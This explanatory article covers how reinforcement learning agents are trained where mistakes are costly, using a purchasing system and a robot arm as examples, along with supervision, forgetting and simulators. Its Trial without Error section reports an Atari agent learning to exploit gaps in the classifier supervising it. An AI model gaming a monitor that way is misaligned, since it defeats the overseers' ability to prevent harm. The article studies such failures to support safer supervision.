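# Training reinforcement learning agents where mistakes cost money or cause damage: simulators, supervision and staged release

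## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves at a task by trying actions and measuring the results. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a warehouse, or a robot and its workbench. Much of machine learning starts from examples with the right answer attached, such as photographs that a person has labelled. A reinforcement learning agent instead receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things are going, and it has to try actions to find out which ones bring more reward.

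Reinforcement learning became famous through programs that play Go and video games. Companies and laboratories also apply it to business decisions and machinery. An agent learning to buy stock spends real money on bad purchases, and a robot arm learning to fit parts together can break them.

### State, action, reward and return

Training runs in time steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and responds with an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action and partly for other reasons, and the agent receives a reward and a new state. (Strictly, a state describes the world completely and an observation is the part that reaches the agent. The usual notation blurs the two, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, explains.)

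The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, and training consists of changing those numbers.

A single reward is a poor guide, because an action that pays now may cost more later. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onward and counts later ones for less:

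G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. According to OpenAI, future rewards are discounted because "cash now is better than cash later" and because a sum that never ends may have no finite value otherwise. The same policy can earn a different return each time it runs because chance affects what happens. The agent's goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal in much the same way.

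### A purchasing system and a robot arm

In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues describe a purchasing agent they built at Amazon. Each week, the agent chooses how many units of each product to order. The state includes the stock on hand, the orders on their way, past demand, price and cost, visits to the product's web page and the time until public holidays. Stock arrives after a random delay, often of several weeks, and a later order can arrive before an earlier one. When customers want more than the warehouse holds, the retailer loses the extra sales, since shoppers tend to go to a competitor. The week's reward is the revenue from units sold minus the cost of units ordered.

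That reward is misleading over a single week. Suppose a product costs the retailer $12, sells for $20 and finds 100 buyers a week, and stock arrives three weeks after it is ordered (the figures are invented). If the shelf is full today, ordering 100 units gives a reward of $2,000 − $1,200 = $800, while ordering none gives $2,000. Ordering nothing always gives the higher reward that week, but three weeks later the shelf is empty and the retailer loses $2,000 of sales. Only the return includes both that loss and the $1,200 saved.

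The second case is a robot arm that learns to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. This is one of the tasks in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system called HIL-SERL. The state combines images from two wrist cameras with the gripper's position, its velocity and the forces on it. Ten times a second, the policy outputs a command of six numbers that set how the gripper should move and turn. A conventional controller, running a thousand times a second, converts each command into joint torques. Each attempt, or episode, lasts at most 100 steps (ten seconds), and then a scripted motion takes the arm back for another try.

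The arm earns a reward only when the card is in its slot. An image classifier, a separate program that the researchers trained on pictures of successes and failures, checks for this at every step. The discount factor for this task is 0.97, so if success is worth 1, inserting the card at step 50 adds about 0.22 to the return from the start of the attempt, while inserting it at step 100 adds about 0.05. Discounting therefore favors faster insertions, although the reward itself doesn't depend on speed.

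### The training loop

On the robot arm, training goes round a short loop:

1. Act. The policy turns the latest images and force readings into a motion command, and the arm starts to carry it out.
2. Record. The program stores the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. This store is the replay buffer.
3. Update. The training algorithm draws a batch of stored records and changes the numbers inside the policy, so that actions with higher expected returns become more likely.
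4. Repeat, using the changed policy.

To update the policy, Luo and colleagues use a second neural network that estimates the return that will follow any action in any state. For each record in the batch, the algorithm moves this estimate toward a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. It then shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates.

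When the arm seats a card for the first time, the estimate for the final command rises toward 1. Later updates move the estimate for the command before it toward 0.97, and the one before that toward 0.94, so the movements that led to the success are gradually credited too. Without a recorded success, every reward is zero and the updates can't distinguish good commands from bad ones. Adding a few recorded human demonstrations to the buffer avoids this problem. Some other algorithms don't use these estimates and adjust the policy directly from the returns.

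Acting and updating can also happen at the same time. The learning program sends a new version of the policy to the robot arm from time to time while the arm keeps working, so a partly trained policy controls the arm. A policy is partly trained if training is still changing it, or if engineers have just retrained it and not yet tested it in use. For example, a purchasing policy that a retailer retrained last night is partly trained this morning, even if last month's version did well.

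### Exploration, and why early actions are close to random

The agent can learn only from actions that it, a person or another program has taken. If the purchasing agent always orders 100 units, its records contain no evidence about ordering 150. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. It competes with earning reward, because in any week that the agent tests 150 units, it doesn't place the best order it has found so far. One test is not enough, because demand varies from week to week and a good result may be luck. The agent has to try the same quantity many times before its estimate is reliable.

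At the start of training, almost all of an agent's actions are exploration. The numbers inside a new neural network normally start at random values, so its first outputs are unrelated to the task. Designers often add more randomness deliberately. For example, OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.sac.sac*, a published training program, has a setting for how many steps the agent takes uniformly random actions before it starts using its policy to choose them.

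After that, many policies still draw each action partly by chance. In the purchasing set-up of Madeka and colleagues, such a policy outputs the centre and width of a bell curve. The program draws a number from the curve and multiplies it by the product's recent average demand to get the order. For a product that sells 100 units a week, a draw of 0.2 means an order of 20 units and a draw of 6 means 600. Early in training the curve may be wide and centred on the wrong quantities, but it usually narrows around quantities that have earned good returns.

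*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that exploration which follows a coherent plan over a long period could do more harm than random actions. If the purchasing agent places random orders of 600, 0 and 40 units, they partly cancel out, whereas a plan to test large orders for a whole quarter fills the warehouse.

### What a bad action costs

When the purchasing agent orders 600 units where 100 would do, the retailer pays $6,000 for stock it doesn't need. The money and the warehouse space stay tied up until the surplus sells, perhaps at a markdown. The retailer sees the payment immediately but can't tell from it alone whether the order was a mistake, because a sensible order ahead of a holiday would look the same that week. The mistake becomes visible over the following weeks, as the extra stock doesn't sell.

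Ordering too little is harder to notice. The retailer loses its $8 margin on every missed sale, and the customer goes without or buys elsewhere, but none of this shows until the missing delivery would have arrived. With a three-week delay, the agent has by then placed at least two more rounds of orders, possibly repeating the error in each and across thousands of products.

The robot arm's mistakes cause physical damage, usually quickly. The controller acts like a spring, so the arm pushes harder the further it is from its commanded position. If the gripper is already touching the motherboard, a distant target can cause a hard collision within a fraction of a second. Even slightly too much force can tilt the card in the gripper. The laboratory or factory pays for the broken parts and lost time, and a person within reach of the arm could be hurt. Some damage, such as a hairline crack, goes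 unnoticed until the computer fails to start.

The reward reflects very little of this. An attempt scores zero whether the card gently misses the slot or snaps. Training does not directly favor the gentle failure unless the designers add a penalty for force or damage.

### Why the same loop is harmless in a video game

Researchers developed many of these algorithms on Atari console games, where an agent can play badly for as long as it needs to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that the harm in such a game is limited to the agent losing some points or taking some damage on the screen. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that loses returns to the starting state, so it can recover from any mistake and has little incentive to explore carefully. The same work adds that the algorithms of its time learned about bad states only by visiting them,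 which an agent can do safely in a game.

*Trial without Error* (2017) says that the people who run Atari agents don't care if the agents die millions of times while learning to master a game. To study dangerous mistakes in these games, the paper had to invent some. For instance, it counted it as a catastrophe if the agent in *Space Invaders* shot its own defensive barriers.

The robot arm has part of this protection, because a scripted motion can return the gripper to its starting position but cannot repair a broken slot. The purchasing system cannot be reset. The stock in the warehouse next Monday will depend on the last two months of orders, and the agent has to continue from that stock.

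### Real system, simulator or past records

The loop needs experience, and designers can choose where it comes from. Online learning means learning from the results of the agent's own actions on the real system. The results are genuine and so are the costs. It can also be slow: a purchasing agent that decides once a week makes 52 decisions a year for each product. (Many papers use "online" for training in a simulator too. The narrower sense is more useful here, since the whole difficulty is who pays for the mistakes.)

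A simulator is a program that stands in for the real system and returns the result of each action. The training loop stays the same, but a simulated collision or warehouse full of unsold stock causes no real damage or loss, and a simulated year can pass in moments. A simulator gives the purchasing agent or the robot arm the same advantages that Atari agents always had. However, the real system may respond differently, and the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does is called the simulation gap.

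*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline learning as learning from previously collected data, with no additional online collection. For the retailer, the data would be years of past orders, deliveries and sales, and for the robot arm, a log of earlier attempts. This removes the act step from the loop, so the agent takes no new actions on the real system and cannot explore. If no buyer ever ordered 600 units, for example, the records contain no direct evidence of what happens then.

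*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes two related terms that cause confusion. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, but it often keeps collecting new data. "Batch" learning can mean either offline learning or collecting data in rounds.

Designers can combine these sources, for example by training in a simulator first and continuing online. Even a policy trained entirely on records must eventually perform well in the real environment, and nobody has seen it act there before it places its first order or sends its first motion command.

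## Why a partly trained policy cannot be left alone

A partly trained policy needs supervision, meaning that a person or another program watches its actions and can replace a dangerous one before it takes effect. This need comes from how reinforcement learning works, and careful engineering and a good algorithm cannot remove it entirely.

### Learning about harm by causing it

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its task cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones. In the robot arm's first minutes, the estimates for a command that drives the card into the motherboard and one that lifts it clear differ only by chance. The estimate for the damaging command falls after the arm has carried it out and the program has recorded a bad result, and only if the designers have attached a penalty to damage. *Trial without Error* describes this as a basic limit of model-free agents, which learn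 what actions are worth without building a model of how their environment works. Such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

Neural networks generalise, so an agent can learn that an action is harmful from trying similar ones. One snapped card may lower the estimated value of many hard pushes, so the arm needn't break a card in every possible way. An agent with a good model of its environment could in principle avoid harmful actions unlike any it has tried, much as chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever touched. But the agent must either build that model from its own experience, which has to include some evidence of the danger, or get it from engineers as prior knowledge.

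### Estimates for untried actions

Estimates are least reliable for the actions the agent has never taken, and training tends to push the policy toward exactly those actions.

Suppose a retailer's records for a product cover orders of 50 to 150 units, from a period when the product kept selling out, so larger orders earned more. A neural network trained on these records to estimate earnings will return a number for any order size, including 600 units. The most common kind of network tends to extend the trend at the edge of its data in a straight line (*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, 2025). Because earnings were rising at 150 units, the network would give 600 units a higher estimate than any order in the records.

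Choosing the highest estimate makes this worse, even when the errors are random. If ten order sizes are all worth $500 and each estimate is wrong by up to $200 in either direction, the highest estimate will be about $660 on average. The policy then moves toward that order size only because its estimate was too high.

The 2025 work measured the effect by training a value estimate on the actions recorded in standard data sets from simulated tasks, then looking up which action it rated highest. In four data sets, the recorded actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 of the largest possible size, while the top-rated actions averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. Large actions aren't always bad, but these were near the limit of what the machine could do, where the records offered little or no support. For a robot arm, such an action could mean pushing about as hard as the motors allow.

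An agent that is learning online eventually corrects the error. It orders 600 units, the sales don't come, and the estimate falls. By then the retailer has a warehouse full of unsold stock, and the next untried action may have an inflated estimate too.

### Delayed results

A repeated mistake costs more the longer it lasts, and delay makes it last longer. In another invented example, with cheaper items, a retailer gives a new policy control of 10,000 items. Each sells 100 units a week and costs the retailer $8 a unit, and deliveries take six weeks. Early in training, the policy's orders average 250 units.

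| | One item | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered each week | 250 units ($2,000) | $20 million |
| Needed each week | 100 units ($800) | $8 million |
| Surplus each week | 150 units ($1,200) | $12 million |
| Surplus over six weeks | 900 units ($7,200) | $72 million |

During those six weeks, the agent gets no feedback that distinguishes these orders from good ones, because the payments alone don't reveal a mistake and no surplus reaches the shelf until the first delivery. By then the retailer has committed $72 million to surplus stock. Even if the retailer stops ordering that day, six deliveries of 250 units are still coming, enough for 15 weeks of sales.

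The $72 million is what the surplus cost, and it may not all be lost. Tinned food would sell eventually. If the surplus were all last season's coats, they might sell for half their cost, a loss of $36 million. The size of the error would also vary from item to item. These errors are probably not independent, because one network places all the orders and a badly set parameter can inflate thousands of them together. Fewer errors would therefore cancel out across the 10,000 items than if they were independent.

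A person could catch this in the first week by comparing the $20 million bill with the $8 million expected from the items' normal sales. A program that learns only from its rewards has to wait for the deliveries to learn of the mistake.

Delay also makes learning harder, since the agent has to take account of every order still on its way. With six outstanding deliveries and 20 possible sizes for each, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations before counting the stock on the shelf. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the delay, which hurts general-purpose learning methods. Algorithms designed for inventory are much less affected. For one of them, *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) proves an upper limit on the extra cost the retailer pays while the agent learns. The limit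 is proportional to the delay, so it is twice as high for a six-week wait as for a three-week one.

The result of most robot arm commands is clear within a second, but wear builds up slowly. Many training programs add a fresh random number to each command, which makes the motion jerky. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that jerky motion can damage motors, and reports drawbacks of this kind of exploration on three real robots. In *The Open Ant* (2026), a walking robot gradually wore holes in its feet while it was learning. The damage built up over many steps, so the agent had no single bad result to learn from.

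### Irreversible harm

A retailer can usually pay for surplus stock and stay in business, but some mistakes are irreversible, such as injuring a worker, wrecking a prototype or bankrupting a shop.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most theory of learning by trial and error does not cover mistakes with permanent effects. Reinforcement learning theory typically assumes either that no action has such effects or that the agent returns to a starting point after each episode. The usual guarantee is that the agent's average shortfall per step, compared with a good policy, shrinks toward zero over time. An agent can meet that guarantee and still cause any number of disasters, as long as they become rare enough.

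Plaut and colleagues measure something else. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened so far, the chance of avoiding one altogether is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × μ₃ × … × μ_T

Even a small chance of error per command adds up to a large risk over a long run. Suppose each command to a robot arm is independently 99.9% likely to be safe. After 1,000 commands, which take 100 seconds at ten a second, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

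In one set-up, the agent can ask a mentor what to do. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks can both fall toward zero.

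"Worst case" here means that an opponent may choose the situations the agent meets. The first result rules out a general guarantee for an agent that stops asking, but it doesn't show that a given warehouse robot will fail, because no opponent is choosing the situations that robot meets. The second result gives some support to reducing supervision gradually, once there is evidence that the agent has learned what its supervisor knows.

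### How further training erases caution

Agents built on neural networks often repeat serious mistakes they have already made. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains why.

After a few collisions, the robot arm's value estimates for hard pushes are low, and it stops pushing hard. Its new experience then contains no collisions, and because the replay buffer has limited room, successful insertions gradually replace the old collisions. Keeping every record only slows this process, because collisions still become a tiny share of what the algorithm samples. Meanwhile, each update for some other action changes weights that the whole network shares, so the estimates for hard pushes drift, and the recent data contains no collisions to correct them. Eventually one estimate rises high enough for the arm to try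 a hard push again.

Researchers call a network's loss of what it had learned "catastrophic forgetting", whatever the consequences. An agent that kept a separate table entry for each state and action would not forget this way, but a table is useless for camera images or 10,000 products. Lipton and colleagues found that a standard algorithm kept returning to catastrophic states as long as it kept learning, even on toy problems.

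### Human blocking in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders and three colleagues tested whether a person could prevent such mistakes from the first step. The experiment is old for this field, but it measured the forgetting, the supervision and the human labour together.

The researchers chose three games and defined one event in each as a catastrophe. In *Pong*, the agent's paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, the agent must not shoot its own barriers. In *Road Runner*, it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the supervisor needed to recognise danger but did not need to play the game well.

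For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on the stored decisions to block or allow, and set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then replaced the person, supervising the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

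Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervision prevented all catastrophes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. The *Pong* classifier also blocked every catastrophe by agents it hadn't trained with, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In *Road Runner*, supervision reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

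*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could gain from dying. A well-timed death sent it back to repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the classifier worked for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait for the Coyote to catch it in the top right corner, which the classifier did not recognise as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the unsupervised level. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A program that supervises an agent therefore needs checking too, because the agent can learn to exploit its gaps.

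The researchers also trained agents by penalizing catastrophes heavily without blocking any actions. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no catastrophe could bring a net gain. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be heading toward zero in any of the three games.

To find out why, the team counted how often the *Pong* agent subject to both penalties and blocking still tried to enter the zone. They compared a policy that chose its actions partly at random with one that always took its top-rated action, testing each with learning on and off.

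| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on, the rate of catastrophic attempts was higher without random exploration, at about one in every 13 episodes. Only switching off learning lowered it, which strongly suggests that the cause was forgetting rather than exploration. The network's outputs support this explanation. Long after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

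### What the human labour would cost

*Trial without Error* also gives a formula for the time a person has to spend:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time it takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations the person has to view per catastrophic one. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

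The difficulty comes from ρ, which rises as the agent learns to avoid catastrophes. An untrained agent attempts them constantly, so examples accumulate quickly. Once the *Pong* agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ was around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break. The estimate for *Montezuma's Revenge* was at least a year, because agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges.

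Watching all of training would take a long time even in a simple game. The short 2018 version of *Trial without Error* estimates 125 hours for *Space Invaders*, but its own figures (40,000 frames in four hours, five million frames in total) give 500 hours.

These totals reflect the algorithms of 2017, and agents that learn from less experience need less supervision. The totals also don't transfer directly to the retailer or the laboratory. A weekly purchasing decision leaves plenty of time for review, but reviewing 10,000 orders at a minute each would take 167 hours a week, the work of about four full-time buyers. The robot arm's ten commands a second are too fast for a person to approve individually. Both the retailer and the laboratory need supervision that concentrates on the dangerous cases.

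### Forgetting in newer experiments

Algorithms have improved greatly since 2017, but studies from 2026 still find the same weakness. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots under safety rules that stayed fixed while conditions changed. In one test, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit while losing or regaining a leg every million steps. In another, a robot arm had to switch between tasks, such as turning a tap and pressing a button, without tipping over a nearby coffee mug.

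Methods designed for safety helped considerably. On the running robot, constrained policy optimization (CPO), a widely used method that tries to hold expected harm below a limit, cut violations by about 93% compared with an ordinary algorithm. Yet violations rose under every method whenever the task changed, even though the safety rule stayed the same. A rise on a new task doesn't prove that the agent forgot the rule, because a movement that was safe before may no longer be. But CPO's violations jumped again when the arm returned to the button task, which it had already learned, and Coursey and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had forgotten the rule.

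Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, tested forgetting more directly, though on toy problems. They trained a policy to cross a small grid representing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, then trained it further on a lake with holes in different places. Its share of completely safe runs on the first lake fell from 100% to 10%. The policy still chose safely in 88% of the squares where a wrong move was possible, but the squares where it had forgotten the safe move lay on its route. A standard technique that discourages changes to important numbers in the network raised the share of safe runs to 60%. In a second grid game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, further training led to no unsafe runs on the original task.

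*RL's Razor* (2025) argues that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies examples, and includes a test with a simulated robot that picks up a can. But an agent that forgets even one rule in a hundred can still break a motherboard. In a related problem, language models can lose their safety guardrails in later training, which *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) aims to prevent.

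### Larger penalties

Penalizing harm more heavily can make a policy much safer once it is fully trained. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a winding path that sometimes left its lane, and penalized it for leaving the lane. Policies trained with a low penalty stayed in the lane for the full episode in only 1.8% of test episodes, while those trained with a high penalty did so in all of them.

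With the large penalty, the vehicle's typical sideways error roughly doubled, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Another method in the same study kept every episode safe with an error of 0.53 metres, even though the path itself leaves the lane, so the large penalty had made the vehicle more cautious than it needed to be. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes how heavy penalties early in training confine the agent to a small set of familiar situations, so that it never collects the experience it needs to learn what else is safe. A purchasing agent with a huge penalty on surplus would probably order too little.

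*Position* (2025), which argues for explicit limits instead of fixed penalties, notes that designers usually have to find the right penalty size by trial and error, and that each trial is a full training run. Each run takes computing time in a simulator, and on the real system it also means a new set of early mistakes.

Those early mistakes are the main gap in this reply. Yun and colleagues' percentages describe policies after training, and a penalty can't prevent the first accident, because the agent has to cause harm before the penalty can lower any estimate. A penalty also doesn't stop the agent from forgetting, as happened in *Pong*. Lipton and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, a second network that predicts danger and lowers the estimates for actions leading toward it. Half of this network's training examples come from a permanent store of dangerous states, so the crashes never disappear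 from its data. On toy problems, agents with this addition kept avoiding catastrophes indefinitely, though they first had to cause some to fill the store.

### Starting from human demonstrations

A better approach is to start with a policy that copies people. The purchasing agent would learn first from experienced buyers' orders, and the robot arm from a person guiding the gripper. This removes most of the random early behaviour. A purchasing agent whose first orders are close to 100 units doesn't accumulate $72 million of surplus.

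To do better than a retailer's buyers, the policy has to place orders they never placed, and the estimates for those orders are unreliable. The robot arm can also depart from its demonstrations by accident, since a small copying error may put the gripper in a position that no person ever showed it.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied this stage on a real robot arm. Each policy began with demonstrations and then continued to learn from its own attempts at tasks such as pushing a fragile object around a wall. Further training raised the average return from 513 to 616 on a task where the arm knocks a ball toward a target. But the arm also caused failures that a person had to fix, for instance by replacing a broken object. Adding a separate recovery policy, which took over when a program predicted a failure, cut these failures by 73.1% on average. In simulation, agents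 with a recovery policy still failed in roughly 880 to 3,400 episodes over a million steps.

Combining demonstrations with safety penalties can work poorly. Li and colleagues gave the same demonstration-trained policy to an algorithm that adjusts its safety penalty automatically. On a simulated pushing task, that algorithm finished with a return of 421, against 4,594 for their own method. They suspect that the safety objective pulled the policy away from what it had learned from the demonstrations.

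Results with policies trained offline are similar. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such policies can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment and that further training sometimes makes them worse, depending on the algorithm, its settings and the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with recorded data but adds that this is "not a loophole around safety". The usual requirements for an online system apply once the policy starts collecting new data.

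A careful start also prolongs supervision, because it makes mistakes rarer. The formula in *Trial without Error* implies that a person then has to watch for longer before a classifier has enough mistakes to learn from.

### Stopping exploration after launch

A policy that did all its exploring before release and now always takes its best-rated action can still be dangerous if it keeps learning. In *Pong*, the agent without randomness attempted more catastrophes than the one with it, because its ratings kept changing and so did its top-rated action. An inflated estimate can also lead a policy to an untried action without any deliberate exploration.

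Switching off learning as well is far more effective, and it cut the catastrophe rate in *Pong* to zero. The result depends on which version of the policy the engineers keep. The probability of a catastrophic action in *Pong* varied between updates and reached 0.3, so a copy saved at the wrong moment would have kept the fault. The engineers therefore have to test the saved copy before release.

A policy that no longer learns also can't adapt. In *SafeAdapt*, the policy that received no further training remained perfectly safe on the first frozen lake but never reached the goal on the second. Being unable to adapt may be acceptable for years in a robot arm that always fits the same card into the same board. A retailer's customers, suppliers and prices keep changing, so it will want to retrain its policy periodically. Each retrained version counts as partly trained until someone has tested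 it.

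## Deciding between a simulator and the real system

An agent makes mistakes as it explores, and its engineers decide whether it makes them in a simulator or on the real system. The decision depends on how expensive or damaging real mistakes would be and on how well a simulator can reproduce the conditions that matter. Many projects use both, so engineers often have to decide how much training to do in each.

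### Five questions

The choice between a simulator and the real system depends partly on whether mistakes can be reversed. A robot arm that misses the slot can try again within seconds, so thousands of misses are acceptable, whereas a retailer that has bought too many coats is left with them.

The choice depends partly on how long results take to appear, because a longer delay lets the agent repeat an error more times before it gets any feedback.

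How many trials fit in a day? A faster computer doesn't help on the real system, because the system itself sets the pace.

A simulator can take conditions straight from past records if they affect the outcome but the agent's actions don't change them. Such conditions are called exogenous. The weather is exogenous for a shop that sells umbrellas, and retailers often assume that demand is too. If the agent's actions do change the conditions, engineers have to model the response, and past records cover only the responses to actions people took at the time.

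The choice depends partly on whether engineers can accurately model the part of the task that determines success. A simulator can be wrong about many other things without doing harm. For the memory card, success depends on the last few millimetres, so a simulator that gets the contact wrong is of little use even if everything else is right.

| Question | Purchasing system | Robot arm fitting a memory card |
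|---|---|---|
| Is a mistake reversible? | Partly: the retailer can sell surplus stock, perhaps at a loss | A miss is; a cracked motherboard isn't |
| How long until the result is visible? | Weeks | Usually under a second for a command, up to ten seconds for an attempt |
| How many trials fit in a day? | One order per item every seven days | About 1,900 attempts in eight hours, allowing five seconds for each reset |
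| Does the action change the conditions? | It changes the stock but probably has little effect on demand | Yes, every push moves the arm or the card |
| Can engineers model the part that matters? | Largely, as long as orders don't affect demand | Free movement, yes; contact between card and slot, only roughly |
| Better place to start | Simulator | Real arm, with a limit on force and a supervisor |

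The purchasing system's mistakes are expensive and slow to show up, but most of what happens to an order is simple to simulate. Stock rises when a delivery arrives and falls when a customer buys, so a simulator can calculate it exactly. It can also replay demand from past records. Its weak point is the assumption that demand doesn't depend on what the system orders. Shoppers who keep finding an empty shelf may stop coming, and a simulator that replays last year's demand would not include this effect.

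For the robot arm, real attempts are quick and mostly cheap, and the contact that determines whether they succeed is hard to simulate. A humanoid robot learning to walk may damage itself each time it falls, and engineers can model walking fairly well, so it usually learns in a simulator.

### The arithmetic of experience

A robot that runs continuously and receives 50 commands a second takes 4.32 million steps a day. Simulators are much faster because a graphics processor can run many copies of the robot at once. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compares simulators on a model of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and lists one at 654,222 steps a second. At 50 steps per simulated second, that simulator simulates a full day of the robot's operation in 6.6 seconds.

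Training is slower than this because the computer also has to update the policy, but Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, still trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut the time for a similar task to 0.77 minutes, not counting start-up, on four processors, each more powerful than that card. They ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Even at the speed of real robots, these would collect 43 days of practice in 15 minutes.

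XSoma, a walking system, owes some of its speed to needing less simulation. A neural network learns to predict how the robot moves, and the policy practises mainly on those predictions, which the network produces about 65 times faster than the simulator does. XSoma needed an eighth as many simulated steps as the older method.

Simulated failures do no damage, so researchers can also use them to find faults in the training method. In one version of XSoma, all the simulated robots added random noise to their actions. After about 45 minutes of training, the robots sank into a crouch when the policy ran without noise, and they fell in up to 61% of test episodes. Bohlinger and Peters fixed this by having half the robots act without noise during training. Discovering the fault on a real humanoid would have taken many falls.

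A purchasing agent that orders once a week gets 26 observations per item in half a year. If deliveries take six weeks, only the first 20 of those orders arrive within that time. As an invented example, suppose a policy earns an average of $800 a week on an item, with a weekly standard deviation of $400. After 26 independent weeks, the standard error of the measured average is 400/√26, or about $78. A second policy that earns 5% more, or $840, would be hard to distinguish from the first. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 weeks of data on each policy, which is more than 15 years.

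Pooling 10,000 items gives 260,000 observations in the same half-year, which makes it much easier to tell which policy does better on average. But those observations still cover only 26 weeks, which include at most one Christmas, and a single port strike can delay thousands of items at once.

A simulator can supply as many weeks as anyone wants, but more simulated trials reduce only the errors that come from chance. They don't correct the simulator. When engineers measure how well a fixed policy performs, the typical error is

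√(b² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of independent trials, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of a single result, and b is the bias, the difference between the simulator's average result and the real average. On the real system b is zero, as long as conditions stay the same. In a simulator n can be so large that b is effectively the only error left. The simulator therefore gives the better estimate when b is smaller than σ/√n, with n now the number of trials the engineers could run on the real system.

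For the single retail item, a simulator that is wrong by less than $78 a week is more accurate than an estimate from half a year of real orders. The standard is much higher for the robot arm, because 1,900 real attempts in a day give an estimate of its success rate with a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points when that rate is near 50%. Few simulators of contact are likely to be that close.

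Simulator errors do more harm in training than in measurement. An algorithm that searches for the highest return will find errors that raise the simulated return, just as it picks untried actions whose values are overestimated. If the simulated card can slip through the corner of the slot, the policy may learn to push it there.

### How engineers build a robot simulator

Engineers usually start with rigid-body physics. They describe the robot as a set of stiff links with joints between them, and give each link a shape and a mass. Many times per simulated second, the program works out how fast each joint speeds up or slows down:

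M × a = τ + f − h

M describes how hard the robot is to accelerate in its current posture, a is the joints' acceleration, τ (tau) is the motors' torque, f is the effect of anything the robot touches, and h covers gravity and the effects of motion. The program then adds a × Δt to the velocity and the new velocity × Δt to the position, where Δt is a short interval such as two milliseconds. A shorter interval makes the simulation more accurate but takes more computing.

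*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many ways real robots depart from this description. Links bend, gears have play, motors warm up and parts wear. A mobile robot's battery voltage drops under load, so the robot has less torque for a sudden movement than the simulator predicts.

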